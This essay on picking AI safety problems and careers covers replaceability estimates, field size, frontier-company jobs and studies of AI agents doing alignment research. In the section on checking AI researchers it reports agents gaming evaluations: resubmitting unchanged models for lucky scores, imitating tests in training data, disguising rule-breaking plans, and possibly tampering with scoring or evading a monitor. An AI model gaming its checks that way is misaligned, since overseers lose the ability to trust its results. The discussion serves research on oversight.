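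The last number in the formula is easy to get wrong. It should be how often other researchers would fail in the cases where Ines succeeds. Suppose there is an even chance that A has a solution, and that if it does, Ines will find it and other researchers would find it in time four times out of five. When a solution exists, the others miss it one time in five, so Ines adds 100 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 10. Using their overall failure rate of 60% would give 100 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 30, which is too high because most of their failures happen when there is no solution and Ines fails too.

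Often other researchers would solve the same problem, but later. Suppose a method would prevent 20 units of harm a year, and Ines has an even chance of finishing it next year, two years before anyone else. In expectation, she prevents 20 × 2 × 0.5 = 20 units of harm. However, if no company will have a system that needs the method for another three years, finishing first adds nothing, because the others will have finished it by then.

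### What companies will fix for themselves

AI companies are the most likely to solve many of these problems without Ines. A company loses customers if its chatbot insults them, invents court cases or obeys instructions that a stranger hid in an email, so it has a commercial reason to fix these failures, and it can test the fixes on its own models. It has much less reason to fix a failure that harms people who aren't its customers, or one that nobody will notice until long after the sale. Some failures might arise only when systems from several companies interact, and then each company can reasonably say that the problem isn't in its product.

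Arb Research's figures fit this pattern. It estimates that more than 500 full-time equivalents work "in some sense" on iterative alignment, adjusting a model's behaviour by training it on feedback about its outputs. Most of the industry funds this work, which makes chatbots more pleasant to use as well as safer. Arb estimates that 10 to 50 people work on unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge, such as how to engineer a virus, from a model. Charities and governments fund unlearning alongside companies.

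But AI companies differ widely in how much effort they put into safety. Safety teams made up less than 5% of the staff at each of the five large companies that Arb Research compared, and less than 1% at one of them. Arb also reports that Chinese companies often make no attempt at safety and release their models as soon as training ends. If the most careful company solves a problem and keeps the method to itself, the other companies still have the problem. Ines might then do more good by publishing a cheap version of a known solution than by looking for a new one.

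Judgements about which areas are neglected also go out of date. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Andrew Critch (2020) rated areas of AI research by how neglected they were and how much they might help to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. His neglectedness ratings are now mainly of historical interest, because he published them two years before ChatGPT appeared and the field has grown enormously since. But two of his choices are still useful. He considered the value of learning from an area separately from the value of contributing to it, so a crowded area might be worth a year of study to somebody who will use the knowledge elsewhere. He also limited himself to topics on which groups were already publishing, which was a sensible way to keep the task manageable but excluded problems nobody was working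 on.

### Problems that decision-makers can't see

Company leaders and governments can respond only to problems they understand. Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, calls a problem "legible" if these people find it obvious or can easily grasp it. An "illegible" problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. His argument runs as follows:

1. Leaders are unlikely to release a powerful AI system while they can see that a legible problem is unsolved.
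2. They may well release it while an illegible problem is unsolved.
3. So when researchers solve a legible problem, they bring the release forward.
4. An earlier release leaves less time to solve the illegible problems.
5. Therefore, work on highly legible problems does little to reduce existential risk, and may increase it.

Dai concluded that researchers should work on illegible problems, and above all on making them legible, which he thought was almost as good as solving them. He added that these problems are usually also neglected, because researchers and funders tend to have the same blind spots as leaders.

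His examples of legible problems included chatbots that express a wish to wipe out humanity or help terrorists build biological weapons. He was reluctant to give examples of illegible ones, because most readers would not see why they were problems. He later listed some in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025). One is that AI systems may coordinate so well that wealth and power become concentrated in very few hands. Another is that people tend to neglect risks when trying to do good.

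A commenter on Dai's post said that Dai had applied "the replaceability logic that effective altruists have discussed in many places". Dai goes further than the usual version, in which a replaceable surgeon does little good by operating. He argues that a researcher who solves a legible problem may do harm, because her success leads somebody else to release a dangerous system.

Whether she does harm depends on how likely the company is to wait. Suppose a legible problem gives a new system a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and illegible problems add another 20 percentage points. Other researchers are reducing the illegible risk by 2 points a year. Ines could solve the legible problem a year before anyone else. If the company would have waited for a solution, she brings the release forward by a year and raises the risk by 2 points. If it would have released the system anyway, she removes 10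 points of risk. Where h is the chance that it would have waited,

reduction in risk = (1 − h) × 10 − h × 2 = 10 − 12h points.

Ines therefore does harm only if h is above 83%. If other researchers were reducing the illegible risk by 10 points a year, she would do harm whenever h was above 50%. (Both figures leave out whatever good the system would do in the extra year.)

Many people who replied to Dai doubted that companies would wait. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competition to make leaders release a system even if somebody had shown them a 20% chance of catastrophe. One contract is weak evidence of what leaders would do with a much more dangerous system, but it is a reason not to assume that h is close to 1. Dai answered that his argument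 still applies to whichever problems would hold up a release. That is true, but there may be few such problems. Ines would need to ask of each problem whether a company would delay a profitable product because of it.

Dai had the idea after hearing that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and feeling bad about it without knowing why. A commenter thought the argument fails in this case. Without Carlsmith, the document that sets out how Anthropic's models should behave would probably be worse, but that wouldn't slow the company down, so dangerous AI would arrive just as soon.

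The same commenter thought the best time to work on a problem is probably when it has just become legible, because researchers can then demonstrate it in real systems and test possible solutions. Dai had compared problems that are equally easy to make progress on, but legible problems are usually easier. Paul Christiano, as Dai summarises him, defended earlier safety work with the related argument that researchers may have to solve a legible problem, such as getting today's models to behave, before they can solve a less legible one, such as supervising systems that are more capable than their supervisors.

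Another commenter agreed with much of Dai's conclusion for a different reason. He worried less about earlier releases than about legible problems being solved in ways that make the illegible ones worse. His main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to give more answers like the highly rated ones. A model trained this way might learn to sound right to its raters, which would make its remaining mistakes harder to find.

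Failing to solve a legible problem can also be informative. If researchers try hard to stop people from tricking chatbots into breaking their rules, and attackers keep succeeding, the published results give governments a reason for caution. Ines could therefore do some good by working on such a problem and failing, as long as she publishes her results.

In a 2023 talk, the researcher Buck Shlegeris asked a question that offers a more practical way to choose. He imagined a company about to deploy an extremely powerful AI system, with less careful rivals close behind, and assumed that it was handling the safety problems as intelligently as it could. He then asked what technical research he could do now that would improve the company's plan. This question rules out work that the company would easily do for itself at that point and work that it couldn't use. It favours slow research that the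 company would wish somebody had begun three years earlier.

People who accept this argument can still disagree about which problems companies will notice in time. Dai is pessimistic about philosophical problems. Others expect most problems to become obvious as AI systems become more capable, in which case researchers can spend less time persuading people and more time preparing solutions. A researcher who persuades leaders should consider moving on, hard as that will be after five years of becoming an expert, since Dai's argument implies that further work on her old problem may do harm.

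### Where the researchers are

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety, up from about 300 in 2022, and that another 500 worked on policy, advocacy and similar things. It lists each technical organisation's main area and estimated number of staff. Adding up the organisations that were still active gives the following totals.

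| Area | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|
| **Mixed or hard to classify** | 190 |
| **Interpretability** (working out what happens inside a model) | 122 |
| **Evaluations** (testing what models can and will do) | 100 |
| **Safety of language models** | 82 |
| **Safety of reinforcement learning** (training by trial and reward) | 29 |
| **AI security** | 21 |
| **AI control** (getting useful work from a model that may be trying to cause harm) | 11 |
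| **Several AI systems interacting** | 11 |
| **Agent foundations** (the mathematics of systems that pursue goals) | 8 |
| **Other theoretical research** | 4 |
| **Everything else** | 26 |
| **Total** | 604 |

The table is too rough for precise comparisons between areas. If the logarithmic curve from the reading volunteers example held here, and the two areas mattered equally, the table's counts would imply that the next person in agent foundations adds about 15 times as much as the next person in interpretability (122 ÷ 8). But the table puts each organisation's entire staff in one area, so all 40 of Anthropic's researchers count as interpretability and none as control, even though Arb Research lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British government's AI Security Institute among those working on control. If 50 people work on control, the next one would add less than a quarter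 as much as the table's count would imply.

The total is uncertain as well. The author looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, then made what he called an intuitive guess for each organisation. A commenter noticed that the new figures for past years were higher than the old ones, and wondered whether the current count was also too low, by 50 to 100%. The author attributed the revisions partly to adding more organisations and partly to a simpler assumption about how they had grown.

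Arb Research's figure of more than 500 people working on iterative alignment is nearly as large as this count of the whole field, so the two must include different kinds of people. Most of the people in Arb's figure work in the teams that turn a raw model into a product, and whether they are safety researchers depends on the problem. If Ines wants chatbots to stop flattering people, she should count them, because they may well solve that problem. If she wants to know whether a model could conceal its aims throughout training, most of them are probably working on something else.

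Published work can be misleading too. The *Shallow Review* website lists 34 papers on testing models' capabilities but only six on testing whether models know how to make biological or chemical weapons. Some tests of weapons knowledge are presumably too sensitive to publish, so the area may be less neglected than it looks. Arb Research says it tries to include early and illegible work, but mostly captures research that people can already write papers about. Ines will learn more by asking five people in an area what they are working on and what they have given up.

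### Reasons to join a crowded area

Popular problems may be popular because they matter most. If interpretability were 20 times as important as agent foundations, the people in the table would be right to concentrate on it. A commenter on Dai's post suggested that the most legible problems might also be the most important in practice, in which case Dai's advice would divert scarce talent from urgent work to "fruitless navel-gazing". He wanted to see lists of neglected problems but suspected that many of them would be "neglected for good reason".

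Illegible problems also provide little feedback. Another commenter, who had given up a lot of income to work on them, asked how anyone could tell whether a researcher was making an obscure danger understandable or wasting time. Outsiders can't easily tell, because the problem is illegible to them. Ines might spend years on project B without learning whether her chance of success was 30% or 1%. At 1%, B adds only 0.36.

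Moreover, somebody has to check the answers to popular problems. Suppose a company reports that its monitoring software catches nearly every attempt by an AI system to sabotage its work. There is a 20% chance that the report is badly wrong, and relying on it would then do 100 units of harm. If an independent team would catch four-fifths of such mistakes, and the company would act on what it found, the check is worth

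0.2 × 0.8 × 100 = 16.

Even with a 50% chance that someone else would do an equally good check, Ines adds 8 by doing it, more than the 5 she would add by trying to solve project A. On this view, a second team studying the same problem isn't necessarily redundant. The company may also be the wrong organisation to do the check, since it has a product to sell.

Two examples are encouraging. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published findings from evaluating the other's models. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results from sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for breaking a model's internal activity into parts people can understand, and gave work on them a lower priority. The report contained no new solution, but it may have saved other teams months of work.

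Projects may also differ more in how well they fit a researcher than in how neglected they are. In the example of Ines, others are nine times as likely to leave B unsolved as A. But if B requires a kind of mathematics she has never been good at, her chance of solving it might be 3% instead of 30%. B then adds 40 × 0.03 × 0.9 = 1.08, and she should choose A. Differences this large are plausible in research, where someone without the right background may achieve nothing. They are less plausible between two projects that need the same skills, so an engineer choosing between two kinds of evaluation should pay more attention to which one other people are already building.

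### AI systems that do the research

Whether someone else succeeds in time now depends on AI systems as well as people. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how well AI systems can repair ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, including deception, inventing facts and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief).

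For each kind of behaviour, four AI agents first surveyed the literature. Then five more, all running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method, trained a small model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again, and all five could read each other's results. The score combined three to five public tests. For each test, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed:

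(score − starting score) ÷ (perfect score − starting score).

They then took the geometric mean. A method that closes 40% of the gap on one test and 10% on another scores √(0.4 × 0.1) = 0.2, and a method that closes none of the gap on one test scores zero overall. They also rejected methods that clearly worsened the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

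The agents made progress on all ten. Their leading methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen, and the chosen methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But they did not eliminate the behaviour. In two of the study's comparisons on sycophancy, for example, the full system closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

The study could compare the agents with people on seven of the ten, using 30 ideas from 28 researchers. These researchers had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Running the five agents for that long cost about $130, at roughly $4 an hour each, not counting the computers that trained the models. A person working for eight hours at the study's rate of $150 an hour would cost $1,200.

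The comparison is less fair than these figures suggest, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people submitted an idea and never saw how it performed, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods for each behaviour and the study counted the best. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both improved the score and passed the checks for damage, so the agents had very little to beat. The best researchers at AI companies might also have done better with more time and stronger incentives. The study does show that agents can supply promising methods for such problems very cheaply.

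The agents didn't seem to need people to choose their direction either. Thirty runs that started from a human idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose for themselves. But the agents in both groups had read the same published research, so this doesn't mean human ideas were useless.

In a further, preliminary test, Claude Sonnet 5, a somewhat weaker model, created training data for an unfinished version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the best result scored 65% on an automated check of the ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full safety training. The check measures only behaviour the researchers already knew how to measure.

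Agents did much worse when they had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Opus 4.8 the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how people can control them. The other was about detecting when the data given to a certain kind of model has changed. The agents had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on the model and further money for computing. An author of each original paper then graded the agents' work on that paper's question. One gave a 2 out of 6, the other gave a 1, and both rejected the work.

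The agents had no trouble with the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no help. Of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey beforehand, 9 had not expected this. But the agents had poor judgement. They came up with reasonable hypotheses but dropped them after small, weak experiments. The agent studying personas planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. When AI reviewers told them that their papers had serious flaws, they added caveats and carried on without changing direction.

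Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. They had also spent months on their own answers and might have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw nearly all the same weaknesses. They plan to test newer models, which may do better. The two studies' results also differ partly because one compared agents with a day's work and the other with months of it. Still, both used the same model, so the kind of task probably explains much of the difference. An agent can do well by trying many things when a test can score each attempt within the hour, but not when nobody has worked out what a good result would look like.

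This could change Ines's choice. Suppose project B has good public tests, and there is an 80% chance that somebody else will get AI agents to solve it in time. The chance that nobody else succeeds then falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, so B adds only 40 × 0.3 × 0.18 = 2.16. But agents work on a problem only when someone asks them to. If B is so obscure that nobody else would ask, agents instead improve Ines's own chance of solving it. If that chance rose from 30% to 60%, B would add 40 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 21.6.

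### What people should do before handing over the rest

If AI systems will soon be able to finish a project easily, finishing it now only makes the result available sooner. Suppose AI systems that can be trusted to do research would produce 50 units of good a year. A project with a 30% chance of making them trustworthy six months sooner has an expected value of 0.3 × 0.5 × 50 = 7.5 units. One more paper of the kind they will produce by the hundred is worth much less. People should therefore start with work that AI researchers will depend on.

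One such task is to build tests for failures that have none. Chen and colleagues point out that without a test, their agents have nothing to improve. Some failures are too new or too rare for anyone to have written one, and a failure that is trivial in today's models could be dangerous in their successors. A single test isn't enough, because agents that worked towards only one found methods that didn't carry over to other tests. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict which failures the next generation will have, and building software that turns a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test.

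Somebody also has to make sure that the AI researchers aren't cheating. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a lucky score. In others, it built training data that imitated a test or disguised a plan that broke the rules. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating. But the true rate may be higher, because the monitor was another copy of Opus 4.8 and may overlook the same things as the agents it watches. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection. A more determined system might tamper with the scoring.

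Research that no test can score is even harder to check. Bowkis and colleagues, cited by Chen and colleagues, argue that automated researchers can be dangerous on such problems because people with flawed judgement will miss the systems' errors. Asking another AI system to review the work helps only if the reviewer is reliable. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the AI reviewer rejected every draft it saw, as the human experts did. But both final papers were bad, so the study doesn't show whether the reviewer could recognise a good one. People could test this by giving it strong and weak unpublished papers, including some with errors planted by an expert.

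Dai's critics thought that people could leave many philosophical problems to later AI systems. One asked which problems couldn't wait if the first extremely capable system is corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it. Dai's list of illegible problems contains a partial answer. AI systems that help with safety research will need to be good at philosophy, since they will have to judge arguments that no experiment can settle. If they are bad at it, they may give confident but poor answers to questions about what people should want from AI, and those who rely on them may not notice. Dai hoped that future AI advisers would understand the problems he has struggled to explain to people, but he recognised that they would have to be good at philosophy to do so. So people don't need to finish moral philosophy first, but they need to be able to tell whether an AI system reasons well about it,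 and to keep the power to correct the system if it doesn't.

Some research should start early because it is slow. The training runs in the study by Chen and colleagues lasted half an hour, so the agents could try hundreds of ideas. Failures that appear only after a system has worked by itself for several days take far longer to study, however many agents are available. If each experiment takes a month and depends on the result of the previous one, twelve of them take a year.

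For a problem that already has good tests, Ines could run five agents for 48 hours for about $960, plus the cost of computers for training, and spend those two days on something else. If project B has no such tests, she might do best to write and publish them, so that anyone with $960 can try to solve it.

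## Choosing an AI safety job and building an organisation that outlasts its staff

Ines could write her tests at a university, for a nonprofit, in government, or inside one of the companies whose models they would examine. People disagree most about the companies. A *frontier AI company*, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. It can offer Ines better models to study and more computing power than other employers can, and it will probably pay her more, but it is also trying to build the systems that worry her.

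### Safety posts and capabilities posts

80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, last major revision August 2024) answers "it's complicated" and separates jobs that aim directly at preventing a catastrophe from all the others. The safety jobs include research on making models behave as intended, work on the rules for releasing them, and security work to stop thieves from copying the models. 80,000 Hours thinks some of these jobs are among the most useful anywhere, even at a company that makes the world more dangerous overall. Most other jobs, from designing larger models to sales, mainly help the company succeed and so bring powerful AI closer. 80,000 Hours advises against taking them unless the applicant greatly trusts the company's leaders.

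Being better than the runner-up does good in a safety job but harm in a capabilities job, where the work is to make AI models more powerful. Suppose Ines would get 20% more done than the runner-up in either job. Her extra work would mean better defences if she protected the models from theft, but slightly less time for everybody else to prepare for more powerful models if she worked on capabilities.

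Applicants for jobs in AI capabilities research sometimes say that so many people want these jobs that it makes no difference who takes them. 80,000 Hours considers this argument weak. As with Sophie and the oil company, an applicant who gets an offer would probably do the work better than the runner-up. These companies also pay high salaries and hire quickly, which suggests that they are short of talent. 80,000 Hours also sees a strong moral case for refusing harmful work even if it would get done anyway, as in the example of George the chemist.

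A job offer is weaker evidence that someone is the best candidate when the job is in AI safety. A company can judge fairly well who will make its models more powerful. But when it hires someone to look for dangers, it may choose a good researcher who is easy to work with over a runner-up who would have been more willing to delay a launch. So an offer suggests that Ines is good at research, but not that she would stand firm under pressure.

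Some people defend taking a capabilities job for a few years to learn skills for safety work. An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours argued that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021, so one more person would add only 1/6,000 to the field. But most of those authors weren't building the largest models, and somebody who joins a team of 60 that does build them adds 1/60 to it. 80,000 Hours is wary of the adviser's argument because people could use it to justify unethical actions, but doesn't reject it completely.

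The two kinds of job are also hard to tell apart. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is widely considered a safety technique, but it made models more useful and arguably sped up the whole field. Faster progress isn't always worse, because if researchers slow down now while the world's supply of computing power keeps growing, progress may later come in a rush, when the systems are more dangerous. Others think that nobody should speed up AI until there is a plan for making it safe.

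Critics of 80,000 Hours object that listing these companies' vacancies makes the companies look more respectable. One critic would rather less talented people took the jobs, and hoped that a whole community refusing them together could have an effect that a single applicant can't. A collective refusal could work for capabilities jobs if enough people joined in, as in the example of the forty chemists. But refusing safety jobs would mostly leave the companies with worse safety staff, unless the loss of respectability also led governments to act.

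### People who joined, stayed and left

Carlsmith, whose move to Anthropic set Dai thinking about legible problems, published his reasons for going. He thinks the technology that Anthropic and other AI companies are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's future, and that nobody, including Anthropic, has an adequate plan for safely building *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than people. He also thinks that people in a wiser world wouldn't let any of these companies try. He joined anyway because he thought he was especially well suited to help write the document that sets out how Anthropic's models should behave.

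Carlsmith feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. But he doesn't think his decision depends on that, since a person can do good inside an organisation that does harm. Ines likewise needs to compare the world with and without her in the job, rather than with and without the company.

Carlsmith worried that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who care about AI safety. Caring about the cause doesn't set an applicant apart there, just as it doesn't at Tom's charity. He joined despite this worry because he thought the particular work he would do would go notably better at Anthropic than elsewhere.

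Jacob Coxon made the opposite choice in September 2026, resigning from Anthropic after four months there, two months before he would have received any shares. He had spent three years on research into training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought OpenAI's staff hadn't absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that he claimed only that the safety work was inadequate to the pressure it was under, not that it was fake. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* adds that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its rivals, but expected the race to force companies to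 cut corners.

Carlsmith and Coxon agree about the danger and about much of what is wrong with the companies. They may have chosen differently because Coxon's job was making models more powerful, whereas Carlsmith's was helping to decide how they should behave. Both choices could be right under 80,000 Hours' distinction.

Two of Anthropic's senior safety researchers backed much of Coxon's warning but stayed in their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, wrote that companies carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. If every company reasons this way, each uses the others as an excuse to build dangerous systems.

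David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI in October 2026 is a harder case, because he held a safety post. The Indian Express's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* reports that he had overseen safety reports for 12 launches and helped draft the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. He thought OpenAI rushed from one launch to the next and relied too much on fixing problems as they appeared. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*, he found this next to impossible to change from inside because everything moved so fast. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Earlier that year, Mrinank Sharma left his job as head of safeguards research at Anthropic. In a letter quoted in Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*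 (2026), he said he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions".

These are the views of people who left, and those who prevented serious harm may not be free to talk about it. But Robinson and Sharma held the kind of job that 80,000 Hours recommends, so Ines should take their views seriously. Even an excellent safety report does little good if nobody would delay a launch because of it.

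Employees sometimes have influence. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* cites OpenAI staff who objected to the company's political activities and won clarifications and commitments. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow down automated AI development. Still, 80,000 Hours' review advises against taking a job mainly to change a company's culture.

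Leaving can be influential too. Coxon's announcement drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk in the following days, though the heads of AI companies added to it by calling for a slowdown. Few outsiders could have attracted so much attention. But resignations probably have diminishing returns as well. Robinson admitted in his essay that resigning had become "something of a cliché" (quoted in Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'*). Ines shouldn't count on a dramatic exit to make up for years of harmful work.

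### Is AI safety short of people?

The field has plenty of applicants. Applications to MATS, a training programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Ryan Kidd, who helps to run MATS, writes in *AI safety undervalues founders* that it accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022. In summer 2025 it accepted 4.3%, or about 7% of those who completed every stage.

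Kidd estimated that the number of working researchers grows by only about 25% a year. At that rate it doubles in roughly three years, as the number of technical researchers did between 2022 and 2025. He also considered what it would take for the field to become 10 to 100 times larger in eight years. That would require growth of 33% to 78% a year, whereas 25% a year would make the field about six times larger.

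Kidd concluded that the main shortage is of training programmes and founders of organisations. If the number of places is fixed, as at British medical schools, an extra applicant adds almost nothing to the number of people trained, but someone who opens another good programme could add a whole class.

But a low acceptance rate doesn't show how many good people a programme turns away. Suppose 300 people apply for 100 places, and 150 of them would make good researchers. Even if the programme chooses perfectly, it has to reject 50 good people. A few years later, 3,000 people apply for the same 100 places, and 160 of them would make good researchers. The acceptance rate has fallen from 33% to 3%, but the programme has to reject only ten more good people.

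A commenter with long experience of assessing applicants doubted that MATS was choosing participants well. He thought that the typical participant had become steadily worse, and that half of participants couldn't explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence. Kidd denied this, saying that coding scores, mentors' ratings and job placements had all improved. Both may be partly right, since MATS has moved from theory towards experiments, and Kidd's measures mostly reflect technical skill. The commenter suspected that ratings had risen because newer mentors care mainly about that skill. MATS could check this by comparing the same mentors' ratings from different years.

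Experienced people seem harder to find than beginners. 80,000 Hours says some safety posts at frontier companies are very hard to fill because they can require many years of experience. But MATS also turns away many would-be mentors, accepting only 27% for winter 2026, compared with all of them in summer 2022. So a new graduate should expect plenty of competition, while a senior researcher should ask each employer how hard it would be to hire someone else.

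Kidd suspected that potential managers and founders are scarce partly because the field gives researchers more status and often better pay, so people who might have built an organisation write papers instead. He also thought that a field concerned with catastrophe attracts cautious, theoretical people, who seldom enjoy launching things. He called his post "a lot of hot takes" and acknowledged that, as a founder, he has an interest in the conclusion.

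### Founding something or taking the post

The commenter who criticised MATS also wanted more people to found organisations, but only people who already understood the field's problems well. A safety nonprofit that makes something useless can carry on for years if its donors are satisfied, whereas a company would soon run out of customers. He feared that many young founders would end up selling training material to frontier companies. Kidd knew of only two AI safety start-ups that had done so, compared with about 150 organisations that promoted safety. The commenter replied that selling this material had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more start-ups would soon be doing it.

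Another commenter warned that people easily overestimate how much good they do by bringing others into the field. Suppose a new programme trains 20 researchers, each of whom could do one unit of good a year. If 12 of them would have entered the field anyway, and half of the rest drift into easy problems that don't matter, the programme adds four units a year, not 20.

Suppose Ines has an offer from a frontier company to test its new models for signs that they would sabotage their users' work. She could instead found a nonprofit that publishes such tests for anyone to use. She makes these guesses about the next three years:

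- She would do 100 units of good in the company's post, and the runner-up would do 80.
- If Ines takes the post, the runner-up will go to a government institute and add 30 units there.
- Her work would also make the company's models easier to sell, which would do 10 units of harm by speeding up the race. The runner-up's would do 8.
- Ines is well known, so her name would lend the company respectability, which does another 5 units of harm.

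The post is therefore worth

(100 − 80) + 30 − (10 − 8) − 5 = 43.

If her nonprofit succeeds, it will do 300 units of good. She gives it a 30% chance of success and thinks there is an 80% chance that nobody else would start anything similar. It would also use money and staff that would otherwise do 25 units of good elsewhere. So founding it is worth

0.3 × 0.8 × 300 − 25 = 47.

These numbers are guesses, so a difference of four units means nothing. But Ines can use them to see what she needs to find out. Most of the post's value comes from the runner-up going to the government institute. If that person would instead leave AI safety, the post is worth only 13, and Ines should found the nonprofit. If the company would leave the post empty without her, it is worth 100 − 10 − 5 = 85, and she should take it. If the nonprofit's chance of success is 20%, founding it is worth only 23.

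She should therefore ask the company:

- How long has the post been vacant, and what will you do if I refuse?
- How close was the runner-up, and where will that person probably go?
- Which models and how much computing power will I have, and who could take them away?
- Has anybody in this team ever delayed a launch?
- What can I publish, and who has to approve it?
- If I leave and criticise you, could I lose my shares?
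- Could you move me to other work without my agreement?

Some of these questions come from other people's bad experiences. OpenAI publicly promised 20% of its computing power to its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future superintelligent systems, but reportedly never provided it. Until May 2024, OpenAI also used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies steering applicants for safety posts towards other roles.

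Before he started at Anthropic, Carlsmith settled what he could publish. The company has to approve what he writes about his work there, but he can write freely about everything else as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He said that if he couldn't write as much as he wanted, he would have a strong reason to leave, and he arranged his finances so that he could afford to.

Ines should check the company's answers with somebody who has left the team. Even if current employees are honest, those who lost faith in the company have often left. 80,000 Hours recommends looking for evidence that would be costly to fake, such as large spending on safety. It also advises people who join to keep friends and savings outside the company, because a high salary and shares can make it hard to leave.

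She should question her own plan just as hard. Before she founds anything, she could ask five companies and institutes whether they would run her tests. She could also work at the company first and found the nonprofit later. Daniel Kokotajlo worked on policy at OpenAI before he founded the AI Futures Project. The founder of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had also worked at a frontier company.

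### Keeping a project, handing it over or stopping

Ines's nonprofit will eventually face Tom's question too. Suppose a government institute starts testing models for the same dangers. Together, they do 110 units of good a year, and the institute would do 80 alone, so the nonprofit adds only 30 by continuing. Its staff could instead do 50 units a year on a problem nobody is working on. They could also spend a few months teaching the institute their methods first. They would lose 25 units of work by doing so, but the institute would then do 95 units a year alone instead of 80.

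| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Keep testing** | 110 | 110 | 110 | 330 |
| **Stop at once and start the new work** | 130 | 130 | 130 | 390 |
| **Hand over, then start the new work** | 120 | 145 | 145 | 410 |

Handing over is best in this example, but takes 20 months (25 ÷ 15 years) to break even. If new models will make the tests useless within a year, the staff should stop and put their notes online.

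The answer changes if the successor is the company that makes the models. Outsiders have less reason to trust a company's tests of its own products, so suppose those tests are worth only 40 units without the nonprofit. Even if a handover raised that to 55, the total would be 55 + 50 = 105 a year. The nonprofit should keep testing, because that gives 110.

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, shows that a safety organisation can continue after losing its founder and one of its projects. The project, METR, is now a separate organisation, according to Transformer. The founder, Paul Christiano, is now head of safety at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, and Jacob Hilton runs the nonprofit. It is hard to know how much these departures hurt its research. Organisations that close after losing a founder attract less attention, so one success doesn't show that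 successions usually go well.

Several senior members of OpenAI's superalignment team left in spring 2024, citing a lack of support, and the company then dissolved the team. Its members depended on OpenAI for computing power as well as salaries, so they couldn't simply take the project elsewhere.

Governments that take over evaluation work need the people as well as the methods. The American government hired Christiano, and the British government hired Jade Leung, formerly head of governance at OpenAI, who is now chief technology officer of its AI Security Institute. But government institutes can't pay as much as the AI companies, and a new government may have other priorities. A nonprofit that hands over its tests should therefore keep a working copy and, ideally, one person who could run them again.

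Other organisations can also adopt an idea without a formal handover. In 2023, Anthropic published a "responsible scaling policy", which ties its safety measures to how capable its models are. OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced similar policies over the following year, and 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic influenced them. Robinson helped to draft OpenAI's version, which remains now that he has left. But he complained that the company didn't take enough care, and his successor can follow a written policy without being any more careful.

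### Reducing an organisation's replacement cost

Ines's nonprofit should first publish its methods. If it releases its tests, the code that runs them and an honest list of what didn't work, another group can continue the work without asking her anything. She should also train a deputy and let that person deal with funders and run a whole project while she is still there to help.

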